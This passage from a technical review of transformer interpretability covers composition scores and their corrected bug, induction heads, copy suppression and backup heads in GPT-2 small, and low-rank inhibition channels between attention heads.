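3. Run it with the same patterns, adding the outputs saved in step 2. Each head now contributes what it reads directly from the embeddings, without anything from other heads.
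4. In each further run, add the outputs saved in the run before. This admits paths through one more head each time, and in a two-layer model the first such run restores the full model.

The difference in loss (the model's prediction error) between two successive runs is the benefit of the paths that the later run adds. Fixing the attention patterns keeps Q- and K-composition intact, so the step from individual heads to pairs measures V-composition alone. Elhage and colleagues found that V-composition had only a small effect in this model. Most of the benefit from individual heads came from the second layer, where the induction heads are. Elhage and colleagues expect virtual heads to matter more in larger models, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers.

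### The correction

Chris Olah, one of the researchers on the paper, later published a correction to the composition plot. The team had written a software library to handle products of low-rank matrices quickly, and the library sometimes moved a factor from one end of a product to the other. This is valid for eigenvalues, because AB and BA have the same non-zero ones. The code did the same when computing the Frobenius norm, where it isn't valid. Take

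A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and B = [[1, 0], [0, 0]].

Then AB is zero and has norm 0, while BA equals A and has norm 1. Both products have only zero eigenvalues.

For K-composition, the team wanted

‖W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V‖,

where W_Q and W_K belong to the later head, and W_O and W_V to the earlier one. The code computed either ‖W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T‖ or ‖W_V W_Q^T W_K W_O‖. Both versions contain the product W_V W_Q^T, which is absent from the correct formula. It is large only if the earlier head's values and the later head's queries read similar directions.

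An induction circuit meets this condition. In the Dursley example, the previous-token head reads the embedding of "D" at position 1, and the induction head's query reads the embedding of "D" at position 5. There is no reason to expect most other forms of composition to meet it. The mistaken score therefore responded very strongly to induction heads and filtered out most other composition, which helps explain why the original plot looked so simple.

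In the corrected plot, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but more than one first-layer head takes part in significant composition, contrary to the paper's original statement. The main change is that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, which suggests that they match more than one preceding token.

The bug affected no other figure. The reply about circularity also still holds, because the mistaken norm ignores signs just as the correct one does. The V-composition ablation measured the loss of the running model, so it didn't depend on the faulty scores.

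### Scores from behaviour

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defines induction heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens, because weights and eigenvalues are much harder to analyze in large models with MLPs. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

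*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a formula for the attention part. Take a sequence of N tokens, repeat it once, and let a(i, j) be the attention from position i to position j. The score is

1/(N − 1) × Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed over i from N + 1 to 2N − 1.

If N is 3 and the text is "D urs ley D urs ley", the first term is the attention from the second "D" (position 4) to the first "urs" (position 2).

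This score measures where a head attends on the tested text, regardless of which mechanism produces the pattern. An induction head that uses position information therefore scores as well as one that uses K-composition. A weight score instead shows which earlier head could supply the information and by which route.

A head can also attend like an induction head without strongly copying the token it attends to. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one head that helps translate between English, French and German scores 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 on a behavioural measure of copying. In models with more than 16 layers, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* found a few heads that attend like induction heads but lower the logit of the attended token. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) compared attention scores with causal measures of copying in larger language models and found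 a significant correlation with a lot of scatter.

Interventions support the simple account in small models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small attention-only models, almost all of this improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the induction heads. They consider the same experiment only suggestive for models with MLPs, because an MLP may depend on several heads together.

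In a comment published with the same paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports a more direct test of the attention patterns. His colleagues trained two-layer attention-only models and replaced the attention patterns of individual heads with idealized ones. Removing a head raises the loss, and they measured how much of that increase each idealized pattern avoided. For the previous-token head, exact previous-token attention avoided 99% of the increase. For the induction head, attention only to the first token and to exact matches of the current token avoided about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens in a row avoided another 10%. The single-token match in the Dursley example therefore accounts for most of what the induction head contributes in these models, but about a quarter is unaccounted for even with the longer matches.

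### Composition scores against ablations

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, compared composition scores with detailed ablations. They trained a two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads per layer, to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contains two images with their labels, followed by one of the two characters again, as in "A 0 B 1 A", where the answer is "0". Labels change at random between sequences, so the model has to look up the answer in the sequence. It gets 99.99% right, compared with 50% for choosing at random between the two labels in the sequence.

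Singh and colleagues used attention patterns to identify three previous-token heads among the eight in the first layer. They then removed groups of first-layer heads in two ways. To test V-composition, they used a pattern-preserving ablation, in which the second-layer heads keep the attention patterns from an intact run, so only their values lose information. To test Q- and K-composition, they used a value-preserving ablation, in which the second-layer heads keep the values from the intact run but recompute their attention.

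| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with patterns preserved | Accuracy with values preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| Other five heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |
| All eight heads | 55% | 11% |

The previous-token heads almost entirely affect where the second layer attends, while the other five heads almost entirely affect what it passes on. Singh and colleagues cut the direct connection from the first layer to the output, which lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The large drops in accuracy with attention patterns preserved must therefore come from the second layer's values, so this model has substantial V-composition. V-composition had little effect in the model of Elhage and colleagues. The two models differ in task, size and training data, and together they show that a two-layer model may or may not use V-composition.

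The 34.27% is lower than the 55% that remains when all eight heads are removed. With only the other five removed, the previous-token heads still add vectors to the residual stream, and these seem to interfere with the values that the second layer reads.

Next, Singh and colleagues measured individual connections by keeping only one head in each layer. With the values preserved, the best pair reached 90% accuracy. Each previous-token head supported at least one of the strongest induction heads, and some induction heads could use several previous-token heads, so the connections are many-to-many.

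The composition scores identified the main connections. They were high for K-composition between the most important previous-token head and two strong induction heads, and for V-composition between another first-layer head and the strongest induction head. But Singh and colleagues found the scores "way noisier" overall than the ablations and much harder to interpret.

Part of the noise may come from the formula. Instead of the full QK and OV products, Singh and colleagues used single factors, so that their K-composition score is

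‖W_K(2) W_O(1)‖ / (‖W_K(2)‖ ‖W_O(1)‖).

Unlike the score of Elhage and colleagues, this one depends on the arbitrary way each product is split into factors. But the model uses rotary position embeddings, so it has no single QK product to put into the original formula. The model is also very small, with a width of 64, which gives a random baseline of 0.125. If each head has 8 dimensions, the score averages over only 64 pairs of directions, so chance overlaps affect it more. The result is a reason for caution about composition scores in small models, but it does not directly test the 2021 version.

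Ablations can also mislead. Removing the strongest induction head lowers accuracy by only about 1 percentage point because the weaker heads can together replace it, yet the model reaches 98% accuracy when that head is the only one active in the second layer. When Singh and colleagues removed the three previous-token heads one at a time, only one looked important. They saw the roles of the other two clearly only when they kept a single previous-token head and removed the others.

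### Composition during training

Weight scores can also show a circuit developing. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracks K-composition in a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters as it trains on ordinary text.

For the first 900 training steps, the model mainly learned which token tends to follow which. Between steps 900 and 6,500, it began to use position information and learned common sequences of three or four tokens. Over the following stages, two first-layer heads became clear previous-token heads, and two second-layer heads became induction heads between steps 8,500 and 17,000. The model then got better at using earlier text.

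K-composition between these heads began to rise before step 6,500. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the circuit starts to form in the weights before attention patterns or outputs measurably change. The timing is slightly less clear for the previous-token heads, because some first-layer heads had already begun to attend slightly more to the previous token during the same stage.

Hoogland and colleagues chose which pairs to follow after they knew which heads would form the circuit. Someone looking only at the weights from step 5,000 would have to distinguish these pairs from all the others that compose at that point, because K-composition between the future induction heads and other first-layer heads dropped only later. They also didn't test whether removing the early connections would stop the circuit from forming.

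In one of their training interventions, Singh and colleagues froze the first layer of a fully trained model and trained a new second layer on top of it. The second layer learned much faster when both layers came from the same random starting weights than when they came from different ones. Every trained first layer contained good previous-token heads, so the difference must lie in which parts of the residual stream they write to. This fits the early rise in K-composition, since it suggests that the starting weights influence which channels heads later use to communicate.

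In other runs, they fixed either matching or copying in its ideal form throughout training, so the model had to learn only the other. Increasing the number of image classes slowed the learning of matching but not copying, and the reverse was true for increasing the number of labels. The separation between QK and OV thus holds during learning too, at least on this task.

### Induction when the current token is hidden

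A 2026 study applied the same analysis to a masked diffusion model, a language model that generates text by repeatedly filling in hidden tokens and can attend both forwards and backwards. An ordinary induction head forms its query from the current token, but a diffusion model masks the token at the position to be predicted. Every masked position has the same embedding, so the query has to come from somewhere else.

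Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained attention-only diffusion models with one, two and three layers. They tested the models on sequences of 256 random tokens repeated once, with some tokens masked. Their induction score is the increase in the log-probability of the correct token compared with a sequence without repetition. It is measured in nats, and an increase of 2 nats makes the token about 7 times as probable. One-layer models scored close to zero. Two- and three-layer models showed strong induction, which worked about equally well whether the unmasked copy came before or after the masked one.

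The first layer contains a previous-token head and a next-token head, which write the masked token's two neighbours into the residual stream. In the next layer, each induction head attends to a position with the same previous or next token as the mask. The corresponding first-layer head supplies the information for both the query at the mask and the key at the source, so the circuit combines Q-composition with K-composition.

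To find these connections, Catruna and Radoi split each induction head's attention score into terms, one for each pair of a component that feeds the query and a component that feeds the key. In six models, the term in which the expected first-layer head feeds both contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score, and no other term reached 2.4. The induction heads put 25% to 70% of their attention on the correct source. If the other 511 positions all had equal scores, the correct source would need a score about 5 to 7 higher than theirs to get that much attention, so the terms from the expected head are about the right size to explain it.

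The ablation results are consistent with this. Catruna and Radoi replaced one head's output at a time with its average over sequences without repetition. Before ablation, the six models had induction scores between 3.5 and 4.9 nats. Replacing the previous-token head lowered the score by 2.1 to 3.3 nats, and replacing the next-token head lowered it by 1.6 to 3.3 nats. In the run they show in detail, replacing any other first-layer head had a much smaller effect.

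They also tested sequences in which the two routes led to different answers. One source shared only the left neighbour of the masked token and pointed to answer A, while another shared only the right neighbour and pointed to answer B. The intact models gave both answers nearly the same probability. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards B, and removing the next-token head shifted it towards A. These shifts confirm what each head contributes, whereas a drop in the overall score would show only that the head matters.

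Catruna and Radoi found closer agreement than Singh and colleagues did, but their method also made the weights easier to interpret. They applied the QK matrices to vectors from actual prompts, while a composition score treats all directions alike. They also removed layer normalization by replacing its varying scale with a constant and training briefly to recover the lost accuracy. The resulting two-layer models had a somewhat lower induction score than the originals (3.67 versus 4.13 nats).

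The OV reading is less clear. In a sample of 26 tokens, attending to a token tended to raise that token's logit, as expected of a copying head. Over the full vocabulary, though, the induction head examined raised the attended token's logit more than any other token's for only about one source token in five.

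## Name mover and copy suppression heads in GPT-2 small

In the small models discussed so far, what a head reads stays fairly close to the token embeddings. Heads in the last few layers of GPT-2 small read a residual stream to which more than a hundred earlier components have added. Two groups of researchers still interpreted such heads from their OV and QK matrices, then tested the interpretations on the running model. They number layers, and heads within each layer, from zero, so head 10.7 is the eighth head in the eleventh layer.

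### The indirect object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang et al. (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives the correct completion, the indirect object "Mary", a higher logit than "John" in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference across all of them is 3.56. They worked backwards from the logits with path patching, taking the replacement outputs from sentences with three unrelated names, and found a circuit of 26 heads. Several heads in the early and middle layers detect that "John" has occurred twice, and inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 use this to make later heads attend less to "John". Three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. When Wang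 et al. replaced all attention output outside the circuit with averages, the model kept 87% of its logit difference.

### A copy score for names

On these sentences, the name movers put 59% of their attention on the correct name on average. The more they attend to a name, the more they write in the direction of its unembedding vector (its row in W_U), with a correlation above 0.81. To check whether the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed a copy score from the OV matrix:

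1. Take the residual vector at the position of a name, just after the first layer's MLP.
2. Multiply it by W_OV. The result is what the head would write if it put all its attention on that name.
3. Apply the final layer normalization and the unembedding to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Count a copy if the name's own logit is among the five highest.

Each of the three name movers copied the name in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, Wang and colleagues used −W_OV instead, so a copy means the name is among the tokens whose logits the head lowers most. These heads copied the name in 98% of samples, compared with 12% for an average head.

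The eigenvalue copying score averages over the whole vocabulary, whereas this score tests one name at a time. A head that copies only a name's gender therefore can't score high on it, but a high score doesn't show whether a name mover copies anything besides names. The score also doesn't explain why the model answers "Mary" rather than "John". A head that copies over 95% of names would copy either one, so the choice has to come from where the head attends.

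### The copy suppression hypothesis

The negative name movers seem to make the model worse at the task. Wang and colleagues speculated that they limit the cost of confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* proposes a more specific account of head 10.7, meant to cover ordinary text as well:

1. Earlier components predict that the next token will be one that already appears in the text.
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
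3. It lowers the token's logit.

After "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to "love" in the prompt and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". Without the head, the model predicts "love". In the indirect object task, the name movers predict "Mary", so 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit too, but this suppression is usually too weak to change the answer.

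The researchers first looked for this behaviour in web text. They used the logit lens, which multiplies a residual vector partway through the model by the unembedding to estimate what the model would predict at that point. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which accounted for half of the head's benefit to the model's loss. In 80% of the sampled cases, a token from earlier in the text was among the ten strongest predictions before the head, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

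Most of head 10.7's effect on the loss also goes directly to the logits. This makes it a good candidate for a token table, because W_U W_OV describes that direct path.

### Reading the OV and QK tables

For the OV table, the researchers computed

W_U W_OV MLP0(W_E),

where MLP0(W_E) contains the first MLP's output for each token, called its effective embedding, in place of the raw embedding. If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, each diagonal entry should be among the most negative in its column. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry is one of the ten most negative, and for 98.86% it is in the lowest 5%. By chance, these figures would be 0.02% and 5%. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "their". One possible reason is that seeing "of" once hardly makes another "of" more likely, so there is little mistaken copying to suppress.

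Running the model gave a similar result. In 78.24% of token pairs where the head put more than 10% of its attention on the source, the source was among the ten tokens it suppressed most. Often the source was in the top ten but not first, and in 90% of those cases the first was a closely related token, such as a plural, a capitalized version or another form of the same verb. So the head suppresses groups of related words, which a test for the single most negative entry would partly miss.

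A negative diagonal doesn't show that the head responds to predictions, so it doesn't establish the whole hypothesis. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small models without MLPs in which one head lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to. This head can't read the other head's output, so it can't be reacting to that head's prediction. It seems instead to make small adjustments to the other head's copying.

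The QK table has to supply the missing part. Here the researchers computed

W_U W_QK MLP0(W_E).

Each row uses a token's unembedding vector as the query, and each column represents a source token. A residual vector that points strongly in the query's direction gives the token a high logit, so the row represents a position where the model is predicting that token. In 95.72% of rows, the largest entry is on the diagonal, so a position predicting "love" would give "love" a higher score than any other source token. The researchers scaled all queries and keys to the same length to imitate layer normalization. They compared entries only within rows, so differences in scale between rows don't affect the result.

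Few heads have this property. For the name movers, the best of several combinations of query and key vectors tried gave the diagonal entry a median rank of only 561 in its row.

### Why the effective embedding is needed

GPT-2 small has tied embeddings, meaning its unembedding matrix W_U is the transpose of its embedding matrix W_E. Ignoring position and normalization, the direct path from a token to the logits is then W_E^T W_E. This matrix is symmetric, so if "Barack" raises the logit of "Obama", then "Obama" raises the logit of "Barack" by the same amount. Its diagonal contains the squared length of each embedding, so each token also raises its own logit. Neither property fits English, so some other part of the model has to correct them.

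The first MLP seems to re-encode each token's identity. In one test, subtracting the raw embedding from the residual stream immediately after the first MLP slightly lowered the model's average loss on 3,000 documents, from 3.047 to 3.044. A table that uses the raw embedding therefore describes how a head would respond to a vector that the later layers don't need. Re-encoding by the first MLP is also compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that it was the only MLP whose removal seriously harmed the model's performance on the indirect object task.

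For head 10.7, using the raw embedding would also make the QK table ambiguous. Because the embeddings are tied, W_U W_QK W_E is the same matrix as W_E^T W_QK W_E, and the unembedding vector for "the model is predicting 'love'" is also the embedding for "the current token is 'love'". A large diagonal could therefore indicate either a copy suppression head or a duplicate token head, which attends to earlier copies of the current token.

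The effective embedding gives the two cases different queries. Because the first MLP's output might still resemble the raw embedding, another table used effective embeddings on both sides. The diagonal stood out much less in that table for head 10.7, so the head matches sources to predictions much better than to the current token. Duplicate token heads showed the opposite pattern.

### Is this still a reading of the weights?

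Computing an effective embedding means running the first MLP on each token separately, without attention. This gives one fixed vector per token, so the head's tables don't depend on the input text, as with W_E. The tables still pass through the head's 64 dimensions, so the shortcut for computing eigenvalues works.

Because the MLP isn't linear, its output can't be split into the effective embedding plus a separate term for the context that first-layer heads add from other tokens. A table built from effective embeddings therefore describes a token on its own and may not describe the same token in a sentence. Wang and colleagues' copy score is further from a reading of the weights alone, because its input vectors come from running the model and can include position and whatever the first-layer heads have added.

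*Copy Suppression* measured how well the effective embedding approximates the key inputs of head 10.7. On predictions where the head was most useful, the researchers kept only the part of each key input that lies along the token's effective embedding. Attention to the two most-attended tokens, which averaged 0.21, fell by a median of 0.09. They then replaced the effective embedding with the residual vector that reaches layer 10 when every token can attend only to itself and the first token, and attention fell by a median of 0.06. This vector still contains nothing about the other words in the text, but computing it takes ten layers of the model rather than one. Since attention still fell, the keys must also depend on context.

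### How much of the head's effect the account preserves

The researchers next removed everything that 10.7 does except copy suppression, and measured how much of its effect on the model's predictions remained. The OV part of this ablation splits the head's output into one vector for each source token. It keeps only each vector's component along that token's unembedding vector, and only if this component lowers the token's logit. The QK part keeps the output from the 5% of source tokens that the model predicts most strongly at the current position, according to the logit lens, and replaces the rest with averages.

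To compare predictions, the researchers used the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if they are identical. The share of the head's effect that an ablation preserves is

1 − D(ablation) / D(full removal),

where each D is the average divergence from the intact model's predictions, and full removal replaces the head's entire direct contribution with its average. An ablation that changes nothing scores 100%, and one that does as much damage as removing the head scores 0%. The last two rows of the table come from a separate test of the head's queries.

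| What the researchers kept | Effect preserved |
|---|---|
| From each source, only the suppression of that source token | 81.1% |
| Only the output from strongly predicted source tokens | 95.2% |
| Both restrictions together | 76.9% |
| Attention recomputed from the source token's unembedding direction alone | 25% |
| The same, with related tokens and a fitted scale and offset for each token | 61% |

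The 76.9% is the paper's main result. In the 1% of predictions where removing the head does the most damage, the figure rises to 88.1%. The result depends partly on the measure. Using the head's net effect on the loss gives 82%, but averaging the absolute changes in loss gives only 45%. The 76.9% uses KL divergence, which gives little weight to tokens that already have a low probability, even when one of them is the correct answer. When the researchers applied parts of the ablation to the other heads in layers 9 to 11, many heads kept more than half of their effect, although none did as well as 10.7, so a high percentage is less specific to copy suppression than it may seem.

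The gap is larger on the QK side. The 95.2% result comes from keeping the head's real attention weights only on strongly predicted tokens. It shows that the important attention falls on these tokens, but it doesn't test what in the query causes this. The QK table suggests that the predicted token's unembedding vector does. When the researchers recomputed each attention score using only the residual stream's component along that vector, they preserved only 25% of the head's effect.

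In the indirect object task, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing split the name movers' contribution to 10.7's attention into a part along the unembedding vector of "Mary" and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was slightly more important. In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, their account of the project, they write that they had long believed the unembedding vector was the main query input, until this experiment showed otherwise. The 95.72% from the QK table is still correct, but it describes how the head would respond if the query consisted of one unembedding vector, and real queries contain more than that.

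The researchers don't know what this other part represents, but it probably doesn't belong to an unrelated function of the head. The improved version of the test, which reached 61%, failed clearly on only 57 of 6,000 predictions. In 39 of these, the head attended most to a capitalized word, and they think the test failed to detect that the model was predicting that word.

### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference on the indirect object task fell by only 5%, less than they had expected. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers selected eight of them as backup name movers. Four (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) resemble ordinary name movers in where they attend and what they write. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both.

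Name movers and their backups both raise the logit of a name they attend to, so you can't tell them apart from their OV matrices. The backups contribute little until the name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the model, but didn't test this.

Part of the recovery comes from the negative heads. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of an early component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first component lowers the logit by only 0.3x, because the subtraction disappears as well. Head 10.7 behaves like the later component, since it has much less to suppress once the name movers no longer predict "Mary". *Copy Suppression* compared every later head's contribution before and after removing the name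 movers, and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total compensation.

The backup heads must respond differently, since they start to copy a name they had mostly ignored. To find out how, the researchers computed virtual weights by multiplying a name mover's OV matrix by a later head's QK matrix, with effective embeddings on both sides, and looked at the entries for 141 names. When a name mover copies a name, the negative heads attend to that name more, while the backup heads attend to it less. So the name movers' output normally keeps the backup heads from attending to "Mary", and removing that output lets them do so. This interaction can't be read from either head's OV matrix alone.

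An intervention also complicated this account. When the researchers removed the component along the unembedding vector of "Mary" from the signal that reaches the later heads' queries, most backup heads changed little. These heads respond mainly to some other part of the name movers' output, which the researchers haven't identified.

The two negative heads also compensate for each other. If 10.7 has already lowered a prediction, there is less left for 11.10 to suppress, so removing 10.7 makes 11.10 more active. An experiment that removes only 10.7 will therefore underestimate how much that head suppresses.

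### Suppression during training

*Copy Suppression* leaves open why models develop such heads. One of its suggestions is that early layers learn to copy words too readily and later heads form to correct this. The paper proposes looking at models partway through training to see when each behaviour appears.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied the indirect object task in Pythia, a family of models with publicly available training checkpoints. Early in training, these models tend to predict the wrong name. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model predicts the correct name only 31.7% of the time, although its general predictions are still improving. They found a set of heads that already copy the repeated name at this stage. Changing the name that these heads read at its first mention changed their output to match.

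They then traced the head that most lowers the repeated name's logit in the finished model back through training. At step 2,000, it puts less than 1% of its attention on the second mention of the name and barely lowers the name's logit. By the end of training, it puts 93% there and lowers the logit by 6.22. Copying comes before suppression, as the suggestion in *Copy Suppression* would predict, but Dahiya and Blondin don't claim to know why training follows this order. Unlike 10.7 in GPT-2, this head suppresses the wrong name, so it helps with the task.

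In their last experiment, they copied the finished head's query, key, value and output weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849, which closed 35% of the gap to the finished model. In the versions with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, the same procedure closed 68% and 41% of the gap. Much of the head's function therefore lies in its own matrices, which work even when the residual stream is still far from its final form.

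### The same heads on other tasks

Researchers had described head 10.7 in several ways before anyone connected the descriptions. It is a negative name mover on the indirect object task. On repeated random tokens it does the reverse of an induction head, lowering the logit of the token that came next the previous time. *Copy Suppression* compared heads on both tests, and 10.7 scored highest on each. A single mechanism can explain both results, since induction heads predict the repeated token and 10.7 then suppresses it. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) identified the same head using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Some of the directions it learned for layer 10 were for suppression, and 10.7 contributed more to these than any other head did.

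Other heads are harder to describe by one function. In Wang and colleagues' tests on random text, two induction heads from the indirect object circuit raise the logit of the token after a match, as expected. In the circuit, they mainly pass later heads the position of the first "John". Replacing their output, and that of the duplicate token heads, with output from sentences with a different position signal had at least 88% of the effect of doing the same to the inhibition heads. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of the effect. These induction heads would have a high copying score, but it would not reflect what they contribute to this circuit.

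*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) re-examines heads 10.7 and 11.10 using prompts that state something false and then ask for the fact, such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The three name movers and the backup head 10.10 most favour repeating the false answer, so they copy more than names. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 do most to favour the true answer.

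Earlier researchers had taken this to mean that the two heads support factual recall by suppressing false answers. Multiplying the heads' attention to the false answer seems to confirm it. GPT-2 normally gives the true answer to 412 of 10,000 prompts, but it gives 5,032 true answers when that attention is multiplied by 5 and 5,274 when it is multiplied by 10. At a factor of 100, the model breaks down and gives only 70. Changing randomly chosen heads in the same layers by up to a factor of 10 had no similar effect.

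The OV table of head 10.7 suggests a simpler explanation, because its negative diagonal applies to any attended token, whether or not it is a true answer. Campregher and colleagues tested this by putting the true answer in the first sentence. If the heads suppressed only false statements, amplifying the heads should have little effect. Instead, the share of correct answers fell below 90% at a factor of 5 and below 70% at a factor of 10. The two heads suppress copying in general, as the weights had indicated.

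Even in the original result, much of the improvement comes from copying. In 62% of the prompts, the true answer is part of the subject's name. At a factor of 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts but to only 23% of the others. When the false answer is suppressed, the model often just copies the true one from elsewhere in the sentence.

The size of each head's contribution varied with the type of answer, such as a place or a language, and it varied much more in Pythia-6.9B, a model more than 50 times the size of GPT-2 small. The sixth head in Pythia's layer 24 favours the false answer when the answer is a location and the true answer when it is a language. Its average effect over all prompts is close to zero, so a search for important heads on the full dataset would miss it. In Meta's larger Llama models, McDougall and colleagues repeatedly found heads with mostly negative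 OV eigenvalues, but none that suppresses tokens along their unembedding directions as cleanly as head 10.7.

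## Inhibition heads and the channels between heads in GPT-2 small

In the indirect object circuit, inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Because we already know which of its heads interact, the circuit can be used to test methods that look for connections in the weights. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested the composition score this way and found that head pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

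The paper studied one link of each kind, into queries, values and keys. Inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 feed the queries of name mover head 9.9. Duplicate token head 3.0 feeds the values of the inhibition heads, and previous-token head 4.11 feeds the keys of induction head 5.5.

### Scoring one direction at a time

Merullo and colleagues repaired the score by using SVD to split the earlier head's OV matrix into 64 pieces:

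W_OV = Σ_i s_i u_i v_i^T

Piece i reads the direction v_i and writes along u_i, scaled by the singular value s_i. The pieces are numbered from zero in descending order of singular value, so 8.6.2 is the third-largest piece of head 8.6. Merullo and colleagues compute the composition score with one piece at a time in place of the whole matrix.

The algebra explains why this can help. If R is the matrix with which the later head reads the stream, the score of piece i is

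c_i = ‖R s_i u_i v_i^T‖ / (‖R‖ s_i) = ‖R u_i‖ / ‖R‖.

The singular value cancels. A piece's score depends only on how strongly the later head reads the direction u_i, however weakly the earlier head writes there. The score of the whole head combines the same numbers:

(whole score)² = Σ_i s_i² c_i² / Σ_i s_i².

This average can hide a single strong piece, especially one with a small singular value.

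The real heads show this pattern. Against name mover 9.9, piece 8.6.2 scored 5 standard deviations above the average piece of head 8.6, and far higher than the whole matrix. The largest of 64 random values would typically be only two to three standard deviations above average. The other inhibition heads each have one dominant piece too. Head 3.0 has two, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, which inhibition heads read much more strongly than its other pieces. When Merullo and colleagues ran the model on long sequences of random tokens with some duplicates inserted, these two directions separated the duplicated tokens from the others quite well.

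They also searched for the rest of the circuit by scoring the links between piece 7.9.6 and earlier and later heads. Many of the heads known to belong to the circuit stood out in the plots. When they used whole matrices instead, the plots were mostly noise. They describe the result as finding almost the full circuit without running the model. However, they started from a piece they already knew was important, and they judged the plots by eye instead of counting hits and false alarms.

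### Testing the channels in the running model

To test these readings, Merullo and colleagues defined an inhibition score as the attention head 9.9 gives to the correct name minus the attention it gives to the first mention of the repeated name. A score of 1 means all its attention goes to the correct name, and the intact model scores about 0.7.

They first tested the effect of deleting a piece by setting its singular value to zero and running the edited model. Removing the piece with the highest composition score from one inhibition head generally lowered the inhibition score by 7% to 14%, except that editing head 7.3 alone had little effect. Each drop comes from removing only one of 64 pieces in one of four heads that do similar work.

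A second experiment kept one piece per inhibition head and removed everything else. The inhibition score was about 0.3 with the pieces that the composition score had picked out, but 0.04 with each head's largest piece. The largest piece is therefore almost useless for inhibition, and a reader who examined only each head's top singular direction would have missed the signal.

Merullo and colleagues then replaced the entire output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the direction that piece 8.10.1 writes. They used 200 prompts, half with the correct name first and half with the repeated name first. Negative multiples shifted 9.9's attention away from whichever name came first, and positive multiples shifted it away from the second. Because the inserted vector came from the weights and contained no information about the prompt, the direction must encode the position of the name to avoid, not the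 name itself. Random heads and a piece from a head outside the circuit had no such effect. Adding vectors from the two-dimensional space of 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 at one of the names also changed which name 9.9 avoided.

Interventions along a single direction can mislead because the inserted vector may activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, which Makelov and colleagues (2024) called a subspace illusion. To check for this, Merullo and colleagues patched the inhibition channel between pairs of minimally different prompts. The patch removed 97.5% of the logit difference between the two names and flipped the model's preference in 35% of cases. A direction that Makelov and colleagues had optimized for the same task reached 111.5% and 45.1%. The reduction in logit difference can exceed 100% because the average preference can reverse. Directions chosen from the weights did nearly as well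 as one fitted to the behaviour, which makes an illusion less likely.

The channel is also active outside these sentences. On web text, the inhibition heads attend to earlier items in a list when the model is about to add another one, as in "serotonin, dopamine, and". Merullo and colleagues built a task around this in which each prompt names between 3 and 20 objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. Scaling one inhibition piece could direct head 9.9 to the first or last object but not to those in between. Combining three pieces gave a three-dimensional space in which different regions directed head 9.9 to different list positions. At around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up.

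The researchers then set the three pieces to a point in the region for the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects and reached about 51% with eight, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The intervention used the position of the correct answer, so the model didn't have to work it out. The later heads can therefore follow a better signal than the inhibition heads normally send.

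Pythia-160m has a similar channel. Path patching on the indirect object task identified an inhibition head, 6.6, that affects a name mover, 9.5, mainly through piece 6.6.2. Pythia's rotary position embeddings rule out the usual query and key composition scores but don't affect value composition scores, which clearly show that an induction head in layer 4 feeds strongly into piece 6.6.2. In earlier training checkpoints, adding the finished model's 6.6.2 to the head strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition.

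### Where single directions fall short

In the link from previous-token head 4.11 to the keys of induction head 5.5, no single piece stands out, though the two heads may still be connected. An inhibition head can use one number to signal to head 9.9 which of two names to avoid, but a previous-token head has to pass on which of about 50,000 tokens came before. That probably takes many directions, so no single one would dominate. Merullo and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they limit their claim about low-rank channels to the query and value links.

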